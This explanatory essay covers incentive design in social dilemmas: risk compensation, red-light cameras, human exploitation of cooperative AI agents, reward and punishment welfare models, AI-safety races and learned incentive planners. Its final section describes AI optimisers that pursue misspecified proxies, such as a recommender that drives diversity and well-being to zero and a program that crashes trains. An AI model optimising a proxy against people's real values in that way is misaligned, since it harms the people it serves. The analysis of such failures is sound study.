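Protection can reduce care, much as aid reduces effort. If a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, the driver has less to lose by speeding and may drive faster. This response is known as *risk compensation*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory safety devices had not reduced deaths on American roads, because changes in driving had cancelled out almost all their benefit. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

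Drivers would have to become much more reckless to cancel the benefit of a safety device. If the device reduces the harm per crash by a share r, crashes must increase by a share r/(1 − r) to offset it. Crashes would have to rise by 25 percent if the device prevents a fifth of the harm per crash, and double if it prevents half.

Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts reduced road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

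Even partial risk compensation can harm people a safety device doesn't protect. Suppose 100 crashes a year cause 100 units of harm to people in cars and 20 to pedestrians. Seat belts halve the harm each crash does to people in cars, but drivers have 30 percent more crashes. Total harm then falls from 120 to 91 because harm to people in cars falls to 65, but harm to pedestrians rises to 26.

### Cameras that trade one collision for another

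Red-light cameras are an automated intervention with a similar trade-off, although they work by threatening a fine rather than by making drivers feel safe. When the light turns yellow, a driver who continues saves time but risks a fine and a collision with crossing traffic, while a driver who brakes risks being hit from behind. A camera makes a ticket for running a red light almost certain, even when no police officer is watching, so some drivers brake when continuing would be safer.

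The overall effect is hard to measure because cities often install cameras where there have recently been many accidents, and the number of accidents at such places tends to return to normal even without cameras. The Texas Department of Transportation reported that right-angle collisions at intersections with new cameras fell from 265 to 151 a year, while rear-end collisions rose only from 106 to 111. It acknowledged that these figures could not prove the cameras were responsible.

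Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, found a better test in Houston, which had cameras at 66 intersections. In November 2010 Houston voters narrowly banned the cameras, against the wishes of the police and the mayor, and the city switched them all off at once. So the timing didn't depend on recent accidents at any particular intersection. Gallagher and Fisher used police records from 2003 to 2014 to compare the camera intersections with similar ones in the city that had never had cameras.

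After the cameras were turned off, angle collisions, in which one car typically hits the side of another, rose by 26 percent. Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, reports that in the published version of the study, all other collisions fell by 19 percent. Angle collisions make up about a third of accidents at a typical intersection, so the two changes roughly cancel out.

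| For every 100 accidents with cameras | Cameras on | Cameras off |
|---|---|---|
| Angle collisions | 33 | 42 |
| All other accidents | 67 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 96 |

Gallagher and Fisher estimate that total accidents fell by 3 percent after the cameras were turned off, a change that could be due to chance. They got similar results when they compared Houston with Dallas, which kept its cameras. Some drivers may have avoided the cameras by taking other routes, but this would have made the cameras seem more effective than they were.

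The cameras probably did reduce red-light running. Gallagher and Fisher cite an earlier study in which the number of drivers who ran red lights fell by 67 percent in the eight months after installation. But most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the crossing traffic has moved, so preventing these offences prevents fewer collisions than one would expect from their number.

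Houston's cameras did not reduce accidents, but there is only weak evidence that they increased them. Morel reports that the cameras made no difference to public safety, even after the researchers accounted for injury severity. They lowered social welfare in Gallagher and Fisher's model, which also counts losses such as extra time at red lights. The drop in welfare is less certain than the shift from one type of collision to another, because it depends partly on small changes in injuries and on how the model values them.

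Cameras may still be useful in some places. If the percentages from Houston apply elsewhere, a camera reduces total accidents at intersections where angle collisions made up more than about 53 percent of accidents before it was installed. Gallagher told Morel that cameras could work at intersections that have many angle collisions year after year, but he would prefer to redesign the intersection, for example as a roundabout.

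### People who exploit cooperative machines

A planner might also try to help a group by adding bots that always cooperate. Some AI agents free-ride, but even bots that never do can fail to help if people take advantage of them.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine experiments, reported in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants played games for money, knowing whether the other player was an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. In the Reciprocity game, one player takes a risk purely to benefit the other, who can then share the proceeds or keep everything.

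| Share of people who cooperated | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | 43% | 22% |

Participants took advantage of the AI agents when doing so earned them more. Distrust doesn't explain these gaps, because participants expected the agents to cooperate about as often as humans. A wish to beat the agents doesn't explain them either, because it would also lead people to defect in the Stag Hunt. There, defecting against a cooperator leaves a player ahead of the cooperator but earns less than cooperating, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the Reciprocity game, participants also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI agent than a person.

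Exploiting a machine doesn't necessarily reduce social welfare. If nobody receives the machine's points, a player who takes 100 instead of 70 harms no one. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants reciprocated much more when they knew a human would receive the machine's payoff. But knowing that an institution benefits may not be enough to prevent exploitation. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI agent earned money for an institution, and these participants still exploited it in the Trust game.

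The behaviour also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 66 percent of Japanese second players cooperated with humans and 56 percent with AI agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 41 and 42 percent. The researchers describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, but their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. There is stronger evidence, at least for the Trust game, that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

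Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. Guilt may restrain people in Japan, though the study shows only that guilt and restraint are correlated.

Other experiments have found little or no difference in how much people cooperate with human and machine partners. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), people cooperated with humans 52 percent of the time and with AI agents 49 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only the group's combined behaviour, it predicted their cooperation better than the label on their partner, which had no predictive value. Exploitation may therefore be less of a problem where people can't tell which contributions came from a machine.

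An AI agent's unconditional kindness may be one reason people cooperate less with it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could exchange messages with a new partner each round. Some played with AI agents that consistently cooperated. Others played with "fair" agents, which balanced the common interest with their own and occasionally broke a promise. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans, but significantly less often with the consistently cooperative ones.

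Partners changed every round, so people weren't simply trying to avoid retaliation. They expected other participants to cooperate with the fair agents, and these expectations were the best predictor of their own cooperation. The fair agents also differed in how they negotiated, so this doesn't show that bots should break promises.

### Adding bots to a group

The public goods game shows why reliable cooperation by bots may not spread to people. In the standard version with four players and a multiplier of 2, suppose bots replace two of the people and always contribute their dollar. Each remaining person still gains 50 cents by not contributing. If neither contributes, they each end up with $2, the same as if everyone had contributed, so they no longer have a reason to cooperate even as a pair.

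The bots end up with $1 each, so the total is $6. This is better than the $4 that four people would have if they all refused, but worse than the $8 they would have if they all cooperated. Adding the bots therefore backfires if people who were already cooperating stop because the bots will contribute anyway.

There is some evidence of such substitution. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment on a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a likely loss. Groups of three people and three AI agents succeeded no more often than groups of six people, even though the agents behaved in ways that had succeeded before. The people in the mixed groups earned more for themselves.

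Reliable bots are more promising when people defect out of fear, as in the Stag Hunt, than when they defect out of greed. In that game, 80 percent of people cooperated with an AI agent, which suggests that many would cooperate with such bots in practice.

Where greed is the problem, bots can cooperate conditionally. Suppose both bots in the public goods game contribute only if a particular person does. That person's dollar then returns 50 cents directly and another 50 cents through each bot, or $1.50 in total, so the person gains 50 cents by contributing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that Hintze and Adami found a similar effect in a model, where agents that copied other players made cooperation easier to achieve.

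Bots can also change who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a public goods game in 64 networks, some of which included bots. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 percent. They did better than bots that returned cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, and they worked even when people knew they were bots.

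In the model in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), cooperation was highest when AI agents made up an intermediate share of the population. The experiment by Shirado and Christakis suggests that a planner could start with very few bots, since even one helped when it encouraged cooperators to cluster together.

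## Why more cooperation can mean less welfare

Shirado and Christakis judged their bots by how many people cooperated, the measure most studies of social dilemmas use. The cooperation rate is easy to measure, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in the first section, each extra cooperator raises the total payoff. But it is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a planner optimises in place of its intended goal. It leaves out what the planner spends on getting people to cooperate and the losses penalties impose on the people who receive them.

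Some researchers account for part of this cost by looking for the lowest-cost way to reach a chosen cooperation rate. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) does this for several games. This approach still ignores the players' own gains and losses. In *Cooperation versus social welfare*, a review of the field, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that social welfare should be the main objective, because hidden costs often make it diverge from cooperation.

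### A reward that costs more than it gains

In the *donation game*, a player cooperates by paying a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because a player saves c by refusing, whatever the other does. Suppose each of N players meets every other player, and each player's payoff is averaged over their meetings. Each cooperator then adds b − c to the sum of these averages, so i cooperators add i(b − c).

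Now let a planner spend x on each cooperator, and let a be the share of this money that reaches them. The players gain iax and the planner spends ix, so social welfare is

i(b − c + ax − x) = i(b − c + (a − 1)x)

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. In such a population, a reward spreads cooperation only if cooperators end up earning more than defectors.

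Suppose N = 10, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.5. A defector saves the cost of 1 and has one more cooperator to meet than a cooperator does, since nobody meets themselves. The extra cooperator is worth b/(N − 1), or 0.22, so the reward must add more than 1.22 to a cooperator's payoff. Only half of the money reaches cooperators, so the planner must spend more than 2.44 per cooperator.

The waste per cooperator is then above 1.22, which is more than the gain of 1. If all ten players cooperate, each receives 1 from the game and 1.22 from the reward, so the group receives 22.2 in total, while the planner spends 24.4. Subtracting the planner's spending gives a welfare of −2.2, which is lower than the 0 that would result if nobody cooperated.

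The result depends on how much of the planner's money reaches the players, and it holds even if they choose whatever gives them the highest payoff instead of copying others. Such players need a reward worth more than 1 to cooperate. Because half the money is lost on the way, the planner must spend an x above 2, which wastes more than 1.

| Share that reaches cooperators | Spending needed per cooperator | Waste per cooperator | Welfare if all ten cooperate |
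|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.22 | −2.2 |
| 55% | 2.22 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.53 | 0.31 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1.22 | 0 | 10 |

A reward can make cooperation profitable and raise welfare above zero only if a exceeds (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb). In a large population, this threshold is close to c/b. If cooperation produces ten times what it costs, a reward can do both even when almost nine-tenths of the money is lost, but if cooperation produces only a little more than it costs, hardly any of the money can be lost.

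The model also allows *a* to exceed 1, as when an award is worth more to the winner than it costs to make. Welfare then keeps rising with spending even after everyone cooperates, so by the formula, rewards should be unlimited. This result follows from assuming that every additional award is worth as much as the first, and has little to do with cooperation.

### Penalties that destroy payoff

Suppose instead that the planner spends x on punishing each defector, who loses hx. Nobody receives what the defector loses, so both amounts count against welfare:

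i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + h)x

With h = 0.5, the planner again has to spend 2.44 per person to make cooperation worthwhile. The table compares the two incentives at that level.

| Cooperators out of ten | Welfare with the reward | Welfare with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −36.7 |
| 5 | −1.1 | −13.3 |
| 8 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −2.2 | 10 |

The reward costs most when everyone cooperates, because the planner then has to pay them all. The penalty costs most when it fails to produce cooperation and nothing if all ten cooperate, although this formula leaves out the cost of the inspectors a planner would still need. With seven or fewer cooperators, welfare is below zero.

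An ordinary fine reduces welfare less than the formula implies, because the treasury receives what the defector pays. The formula fits penalties that benefit nobody, such as prison or the destruction of a fisher's catch.

### The last few cooperators

Even an efficient reward can go too far. Nguyen and colleagues' model gives the odds that the population is cooperating instead of defecting, when new behaviour is rare, as

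e^(β(N − 1)(ax − 1.22))

for the values of b, c and N above. The parameter β measures how strongly copying depends on payoffs. With β = 1 and 80 percent of the money reaching cooperators, the odds formula gives the reward needed for each cooperation rate, and the welfare formula gives the result.

| Cooperation rate | Spending per cooperator | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.53 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 5.2 |
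| 90% | 1.83 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 1.94 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 2.17 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 2.49 | 5.0 |

Of the cooperation rates in the table, 95 percent gives the highest welfare. Aiming for 99.9 percent produces less welfare than settling for 80 percent, because to persuade the last few defectors the planner has to raise the reward for everyone, including those who would have cooperated for less.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, found larger gaps by simulating a population of 50 players with the same values of b and c. At each step, one player either copies another, with a probability that depends on their payoffs, or occasionally switches strategy at random. An institution rewards cooperators or punishes defectors, and the researchers average cooperation and welfare over the long run.

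At 70 percent reward efficiency, welfare was highest when the reward was worth about 1.2 to each cooperator, and only about half of the population cooperated at that level. The institution spent 1.71 per cooperator and wasted 0.51 of it, which is half of what a cooperator adds. If it had raised the reward to 2 and everyone had cooperated, it would have wasted 0.86 per cooperator, and welfare per person would have been 0.14 instead of 0.24.

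When punishment reduced a defector's payoff by three times what the institution spent, welfare peaked at a penalty of about 1.6, which produced about 80 percent cooperation. A harsher penalty leaves fewer defectors but destroys more of each remaining defector's payoff, and random switching keeps producing new defectors. Welfare rose above zero only when punishment reduced defectors' payoffs by more than twice what the institution spent. Equally efficient reward and punishment produced the same cooperation rate, so a planner looking only at that rate would have seen no difference between them.

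### When the players pay for the incentives

Han and colleagues also simulated incentives that players give each other. Besides plain cooperators and defectors, the population included players who cooperated and then gave up 1 unit of payoff to punish any defector they met. In a separate version, these players gave up 1 unit to reward any cooperator instead. In most cases, punishment produced more cooperation than reward but less welfare. Making punishment more powerful usually lowered welfare.

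Suppose a third of the players follow each strategy. Two-thirds of them then cooperate, which adds 0.67 per player. In one meeting in nine, a given player is a punisher facing a defector, and the punishment reduces total welfare by the punisher's loss of 1 plus whatever the defector loses. Average welfare falls to 0.44 if the defector loses 1, and to 0 if the defector loses 5. Rewards worth 5 would instead raise it to 1.56, since each one adds a net 4.

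When players hardly respond to payoffs, the simulation produces roughly equal shares of the three strategies. Two of the three cooperate, so the cooperation rate is about two-thirds even if the incentive has no effect. When players respond strongly to payoffs, cooperation stays very low under either incentive unless the incentive's effect is many times its cost.

The advantage of peer reward also depends on the assumption that a gift is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. If people reward each other with money, the recipient gains only what the giver loses, so the rewards themselves add nothing to welfare. They can then raise welfare only by increasing cooperation, and in most of the simulations they do this less well than punishment.

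A planner can also subsidise the people who enforce cooperation. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, put peer punishers and peer rewarders into the same population and let an institution support or penalise any strategy. Rewarding the enforcers substantially improved both cooperation and welfare, while subsidising people who only cooperated made little difference. Penalising the enforcers, as a government might do to discourage vigilantes, reduced both cooperation and welfare.

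### When the best incentive is none

In their study of institutional incentives, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the reward that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to the level at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. In the ten-player example, that level is 2.44. The more strongly people respond to payoffs, the closer the best nonzero reward must be to that level.

In simulations with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 80 percent, the best reward is zero as long as people respond weakly to payoffs. Once their response passes a threshold, the best reward jumps to almost the break-even level. A small reward is therefore a poor compromise, because it spends money on people who already cooperate without making cooperation spread.

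A similar theorem holds for punishment, but the best punishment is zero much more often. The researchers had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to find a case where punishing was worthwhile. They also prove that when reward and punishment are equally efficient, reward gives higher welfare unless both are very inefficient. In a group of ten, any efficiency above 13 percent is enough for reward to give higher welfare.

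These theorems depend on an odd way of adding up welfare. The model starts with a single cooperator among defectors or a single defector among cooperators. It sums welfare at each step until everyone behaves the same way, and leaves out everything after that. A reward that makes cooperation spread quickly gets a lower total because fewer steps are counted. Suppose ten people respond very strongly to payoffs and no money is wasted. As soon as the reward rises above the break-even level, the total falls by about a third, even though cooperation is then certain to take over.

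This method is especially biased against punishment, whose main advantage is that it costs little once everyone cooperates. Han and colleagues' 2024 simulations are better evidence because they average over all states of the population. In them, when no money is wasted, welfare rises with the size of the reward and then levels off. Reward also does better than punishment in these simulations, but punishment becomes worthwhile under less extreme conditions.

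The advice to choose between no reward and one just large enough still makes sense when some money is wasted. A reward below the break-even level changes little, and well above that level, extra spending mostly adds waste. But "just large enough" can be noticeably above break-even. In the table of cooperation rates, the break-even level was 1.53, and spending 1.94 produced two-thirds more welfare than spending 1.53.

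People mostly deal with a few neighbours or colleagues. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 10,000 players on a grid, where each played only with the four next to it and copied the most successful. The institution paid a cooperator only when too few of that player's neighbours were cooperating. In one version, the cheapest policy that kept more than 90 percent of players cooperating spent about 2.6 on each cooperator it supported, while the policy with the highest welfare spent about 3.0.

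On the grid, a planner who minimised the budget would have spent too little. All of the money reached the players in this version, so the larger budget was a transfer and did not reduce welfare. The exact gap may not carry over to other settings, since the players follow a crude rule and each simulation lasted only 50 rounds. But it shows that the cheapest way to reach a cooperation target can mean spending either less or more than is best for welfare.

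### Punishment that people rarely need

The players in these models meet once and have no reputation to protect. Members of a real group can learn who punishes and may then behave well without being punished. If so, a short experiment or a one-shot model includes the welfare lost in establishing the threat but leaves out most of the benefit.

In 2008, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested how punishment affects earnings in a public goods game (University of Nottingham, *The benefits of punishment*, 2008). Groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, and each token contributed was worth half a token to every member. In some groups, players could pay 1 to reduce another player's earnings by 3. Punishment moderately reduced earnings in the short games but greatly increased them in the long ones, where players seldom had to use it. Gächter told Bryner that it worked simply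 as a threat (*Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*).

The threat of punishment was believable because people punished free riders even when they could not gain from it, as some did in the last round. Buchanan's helper gives in whenever refusing hurts, so the helper's threat to refuse is not believable.

The length of the game may also explain some of the bad results for punishment. In the ten-round games that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran around the world, 13 of the 16 groups earned less on average with punishment than without it, according to National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish*.

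Later experiments give a less favourable picture of the long run. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in groups of four. Some groups could not punish. Others could punish once per round, and new identity numbers each round made revenge difficult. In a third set, players kept their numbers and could punish each other repeatedly within a round, so they could retaliate. Each player started a round with 20 units, and every unit contributed added 0.6 to the group's total earnings. These figures make it possible to calculate how much of the earnings punishment destroyed.

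| Average per player in rounds 16–30 | No punishment | Punishment without revenge | Punishment with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Earnings before punishment | 22.7 | 28.9 | 27.5 |
| Lost to punishment | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Final earnings | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

When players could not take revenge for being punished, the long-run benefit appeared again. When they could, contributions were almost three times as high as in groups that could not punish, but final earnings were only 7 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Some players carried on feuds, and spending on punishment showed no sign of falling.

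An automated penalty is closer to the version without revenge, because there is nobody in the group to retaliate against. The experiment therefore gives a planner some reason to prefer a central penalty to one that members impose on each other, but it doesn't test whether people would attack or evade the program instead.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, found a smaller long-run benefit even over 40 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in their groups of four Canadian students but lowered earnings at first. In the last seven rounds, the extra contributions should have added about 19 lab dollars per group per round compared with groups that had no way to respond to free riders. Earnings were only about 6 lab dollars higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

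In other groups, players could express disapproval but could not take anyone's money. Contributions rose for a few rounds, then fell to about the same level as in groups with no way to respond. A threat may work even if it is rarely carried out, but people learn to ignore threats that have no consequences.

Some of the factors the models omit would make peer punishment look worse. Han and colleagues, for example, left out antisocial punishment. People can also use punishment to enforce the wrong behaviour. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports on a game in which contributing was inefficient for the group, and finds that punishment can sustain contributions anyway. Rising contributions therefore don't show on their own that a group is better off.

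Long-run experiments weaken the claim that punishment usually lowers welfare, especially where people deal with each other for years and cannot easily take revenge. They give less support to punishment between strangers who meet once. They also don't justify using the cooperation rate as an objective, because in at least one version of two of the three long experiments, punishment raised contributions far more than it raised earnings.

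### Penalties for careless AI developers

Han and colleagues suggest applying the same test to other behaviour that planners promote, including the safe development of technology. Han had already modelled a case of this kind in 2020 with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. In their model, AI developers race each other and can take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. A developer who skips them is more likely to win but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

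A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a sanction can lower welfare. Two companies race to build a product worth 100. Precautions cost each company 10. If both make the same choice about precautions, each is equally likely to win. If only one skips them, it wins. A winner that skipped precautions suffers a disaster with probability r, and then nobody gets the 100.

If both companies are careful, their total payoff is 80. If both skip precautions, it is 100(1 − r), which is higher than 80 when r is below 20 percent. But a company facing a careful rival earns 40 by being careful and 100(1 − r) by skipping precautions, so it has a reason to skip them whenever r is below 60 percent.

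| Risk of disaster | Total if both are careful | Total if both skip precautions | Effect of a sanction that makes both careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | −10 |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | +20 |

At a risk of 40 percent, the companies are in a social dilemma, and the sanction solves it. At 10 percent there is no dilemma, and the sanction makes them pay for precautions that cost more than they save. A planner who measured only the share of careful companies would count the sanction as a success in both cases. Above 60 percent, a company with a careful rival would choose to be careful even without the sanction. The 2020 model shows a similar pattern: regulation helps at intermediate levels of risk and can do harm at low ones.

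In the model, however, careless developers lose only their own gains, while a real disaster could also harm people who have no stake in the race. If outsiders would lose 900 in the example, the expected loss from skipping precautions is 1,000r, and both companies should be careful whenever r exceeds 2 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, a sanction then raises welfare by 80 instead of lowering it by 10. The finding that regulation can harm welfare therefore depends on an accurate estimate of who would bear the damage.

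The same four researchers proposed a remedy in 2022. Companies could choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and the regulator would punish only those that signed and broke it. In the example without harm to outsiders, each company expects 40 if both take precautions. If both skip them, each expects 30 when the risk is 40 percent and 45 when the risk is 10 percent. Each would therefore sign at the higher risk if the other did too, and refuse at the lower one. The regulator would not need to know the risk, as long as the companies did.

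But companies that ignore the harm to outsiders would refuse at a 10 percent risk even if a disaster cost the public 900. A voluntary agreement can solve the dilemma between the developers, but protecting everyone else requires a rule that applies to those who don't sign.

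## How an automated planner learns incentives and where its objective goes wrong

The interventions discussed so far require someone to work out the right reward or penalty in advance. A program can also learn it by trial and error while the players are also learning. In 2018, Baumann and colleagues proposed an early rule for doing this, and later planners build on the same idea.

### One step ahead of the players

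Each player is a simple program with a single number θ that sets its probability of cooperating, p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), so a higher θ makes cooperation more likely. After every round, each player moves θ a small step in whichever direction raises its own expected payoff, including any payment from the planner.

The planner tries to maximise V, the players' total payoff in the underlying game. V does not count the payments themselves, so a payment can raise V only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one step ahead:

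1. It calculates the step Δθ that each player will take under the current payments.
2. It calculates what V will be after both players have taken their steps.
3. It adjusts the payments slightly in the direction that raises this later V.
4. The players take their steps, and the cycle starts again.

For small steps, the later value is approximately

V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V + Δθ₁ · ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V/∂θ₂

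Only the players' learning steps Δθ depend on the payments, so the planner learns to pay for whatever pushes those steps in the direction that helps the group.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does, so it raises the total by 2. Suppose the planner pays x for each act of cooperation. A player with learning rate η then takes a step of η(x − 1)p(1 − p), which changes the total payoff by about 2η(x − 1)[p(1 − p)]². That change increases with x, so the planner keeps raising the payment, and the players start to cooperate more once x exceeds 1.

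The squared factor makes timing important. It is 0.035 for a player who cooperates 25 percent of the time and 0.0001 for one who cooperates 1 percent of the time, so the planner's learning signal is about 360 times weaker if it starts after the players have learned to defect.

### What the planner achieved

In the experiments, each player began with a 25 percent chance of cooperating and played 4,000 rounds. The planner could pay or fine a player up to 3 a round, and its objective included a small penalty for large payments. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged over ten runs.

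| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only move money between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that has to estimate payoffs | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation continued in the Stag Hunt after the planner was switched off because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game, so a temporary planner is enough. Cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma only because the original incentives returned, since these players have no sense of duty that payments could crowd out. Total payoff there was still 2.60 a round after the switch-off, compared with 2.02 in runs that never had a planner, so the temporary intervention did no lasting harm.

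In the Stag Hunt, a planner needs to penalise both players for defecting, which it cannot do if it only moves money between them. The average cooperation rate of 69.2 percent and the spread between runs are consistent with seven runs ending in almost complete cooperation and three ending in almost none.

The best results also depend on the planner knowing exactly how the players' behaviour determines their payoffs. When it had to estimate this from the rounds it observed, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3 percent, while average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. Full cooperation adds only 4 a round to the total payoff, so this planner would be a poor investment if much of the money were lost in transfer.

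### A player who sees the schedule coming

During training, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later punished defection. Baumann and colleagues attribute the change to cost, since rewarding cooperation is cheaper than punishing defection only while cooperation is less common than defection. Once almost everyone cooperated, the planner paid and collected almost nothing.

The players in the experiment follow their current payoffs and cannot anticipate this. A player who could anticipate it would have a reason to stop cooperation from becoming too common. This is an inference from the schedule; Baumann and colleagues did not discuss or test it.

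Suppose the planner pays 1.5 for each act of cooperation until more than 90 percent of actions are cooperative, and then permanently replaces the reward with a fine of 1.5 for defecting. Under the fine, both players cooperate and earn 3 a round. If one player looks ahead and defects every fifth round while the other always cooperates, cooperation stays at exactly 90 percent and the planner keeps paying the reward.

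| Average per round | Both always cooperate, after the switch | One player stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Player who looks ahead | 3 | 4.4 |
| Partner | 3 | 3.9 |
| Cost to the planner | 0 | 2.7 |
| Total payoff from the game | 6 | 5.6 |

A player gains by stalling even without an agreement with the partner, who has no reason to object. The total is still far above the 2 that the players would get without a planner, so this isn't a backfire, but the planner never stops giving rewards. In a group of a hundred, one player's defections would hardly delay the switch, so stalling would be less of a problem. The planner could also end the rewards on a fixed date, which nobody can postpone by defecting.

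Some later planners need to know less about the players. The planner in *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) uses records of past play to estimate which action is best for each player and which is best for the group, and adds incentives where the two differ. It doesn't have to know how the players learn, and it did better than an earlier method in two small games. Guresti and colleagues warn that incentives can be destructive if they become too large too early, especially if they are the wrong ones.

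### The wrong objective

A *misspecification* is a mismatch between the planner's objective and the intended one, or between its assumptions and the facts. The planner in the matrix games largely avoided this problem because there were only two players and it could calculate their total payoff. Planners for larger problems must rely on proxy objectives and guesses about people. Some of the failures described below are only predictions, and the rest happened in simulations.

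A measure can become less reliable once it is a target, as Goodhart's law predicts, even if nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 tax schedules are equally good, and a planner's estimate of each one's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the planner tries ten schedules and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is about 1.5 points too high on average. If it tries all 1,000, the average overestimate grows to about 3.2 points.

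The problem is worse if the objective leaves out something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources for producing them. A program maximises a proxy that rises with some of these attributes and ignores the others. They prove that if the program settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the program could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

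The main example is a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The program maximises only the first two. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

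| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program first improves the website and then makes it worse than it was at the start. A company that tested it briefly would see only the improvement.

In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited damage. Roughly, if an ignored attribute can fall far enough, and no achievable amount of the others can make up for its loss, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting how much the program may change, or letting people revise the proxy as they see which attributes are running low. For example, the company could add diversity to the proxy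 when the website reaches the middle row.

A designer might instead try to include everything that matters, at least roughly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the 2021 model considers only proxies that omit attributes, and that a simplified proxy could respond to all of them. The paper shows that proxies can lead to disaster even if they omit nothing or are correct about almost every outcome.

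In one example, a program controls two railway switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If the program uses a proxy that is right about the first three but assigns the crash a value of 1, it will crash the trains. With a million possible outcomes, a proxy could be right about 999,999 of them and correlate almost perfectly with what people want, and the program could still choose the worst outcome.

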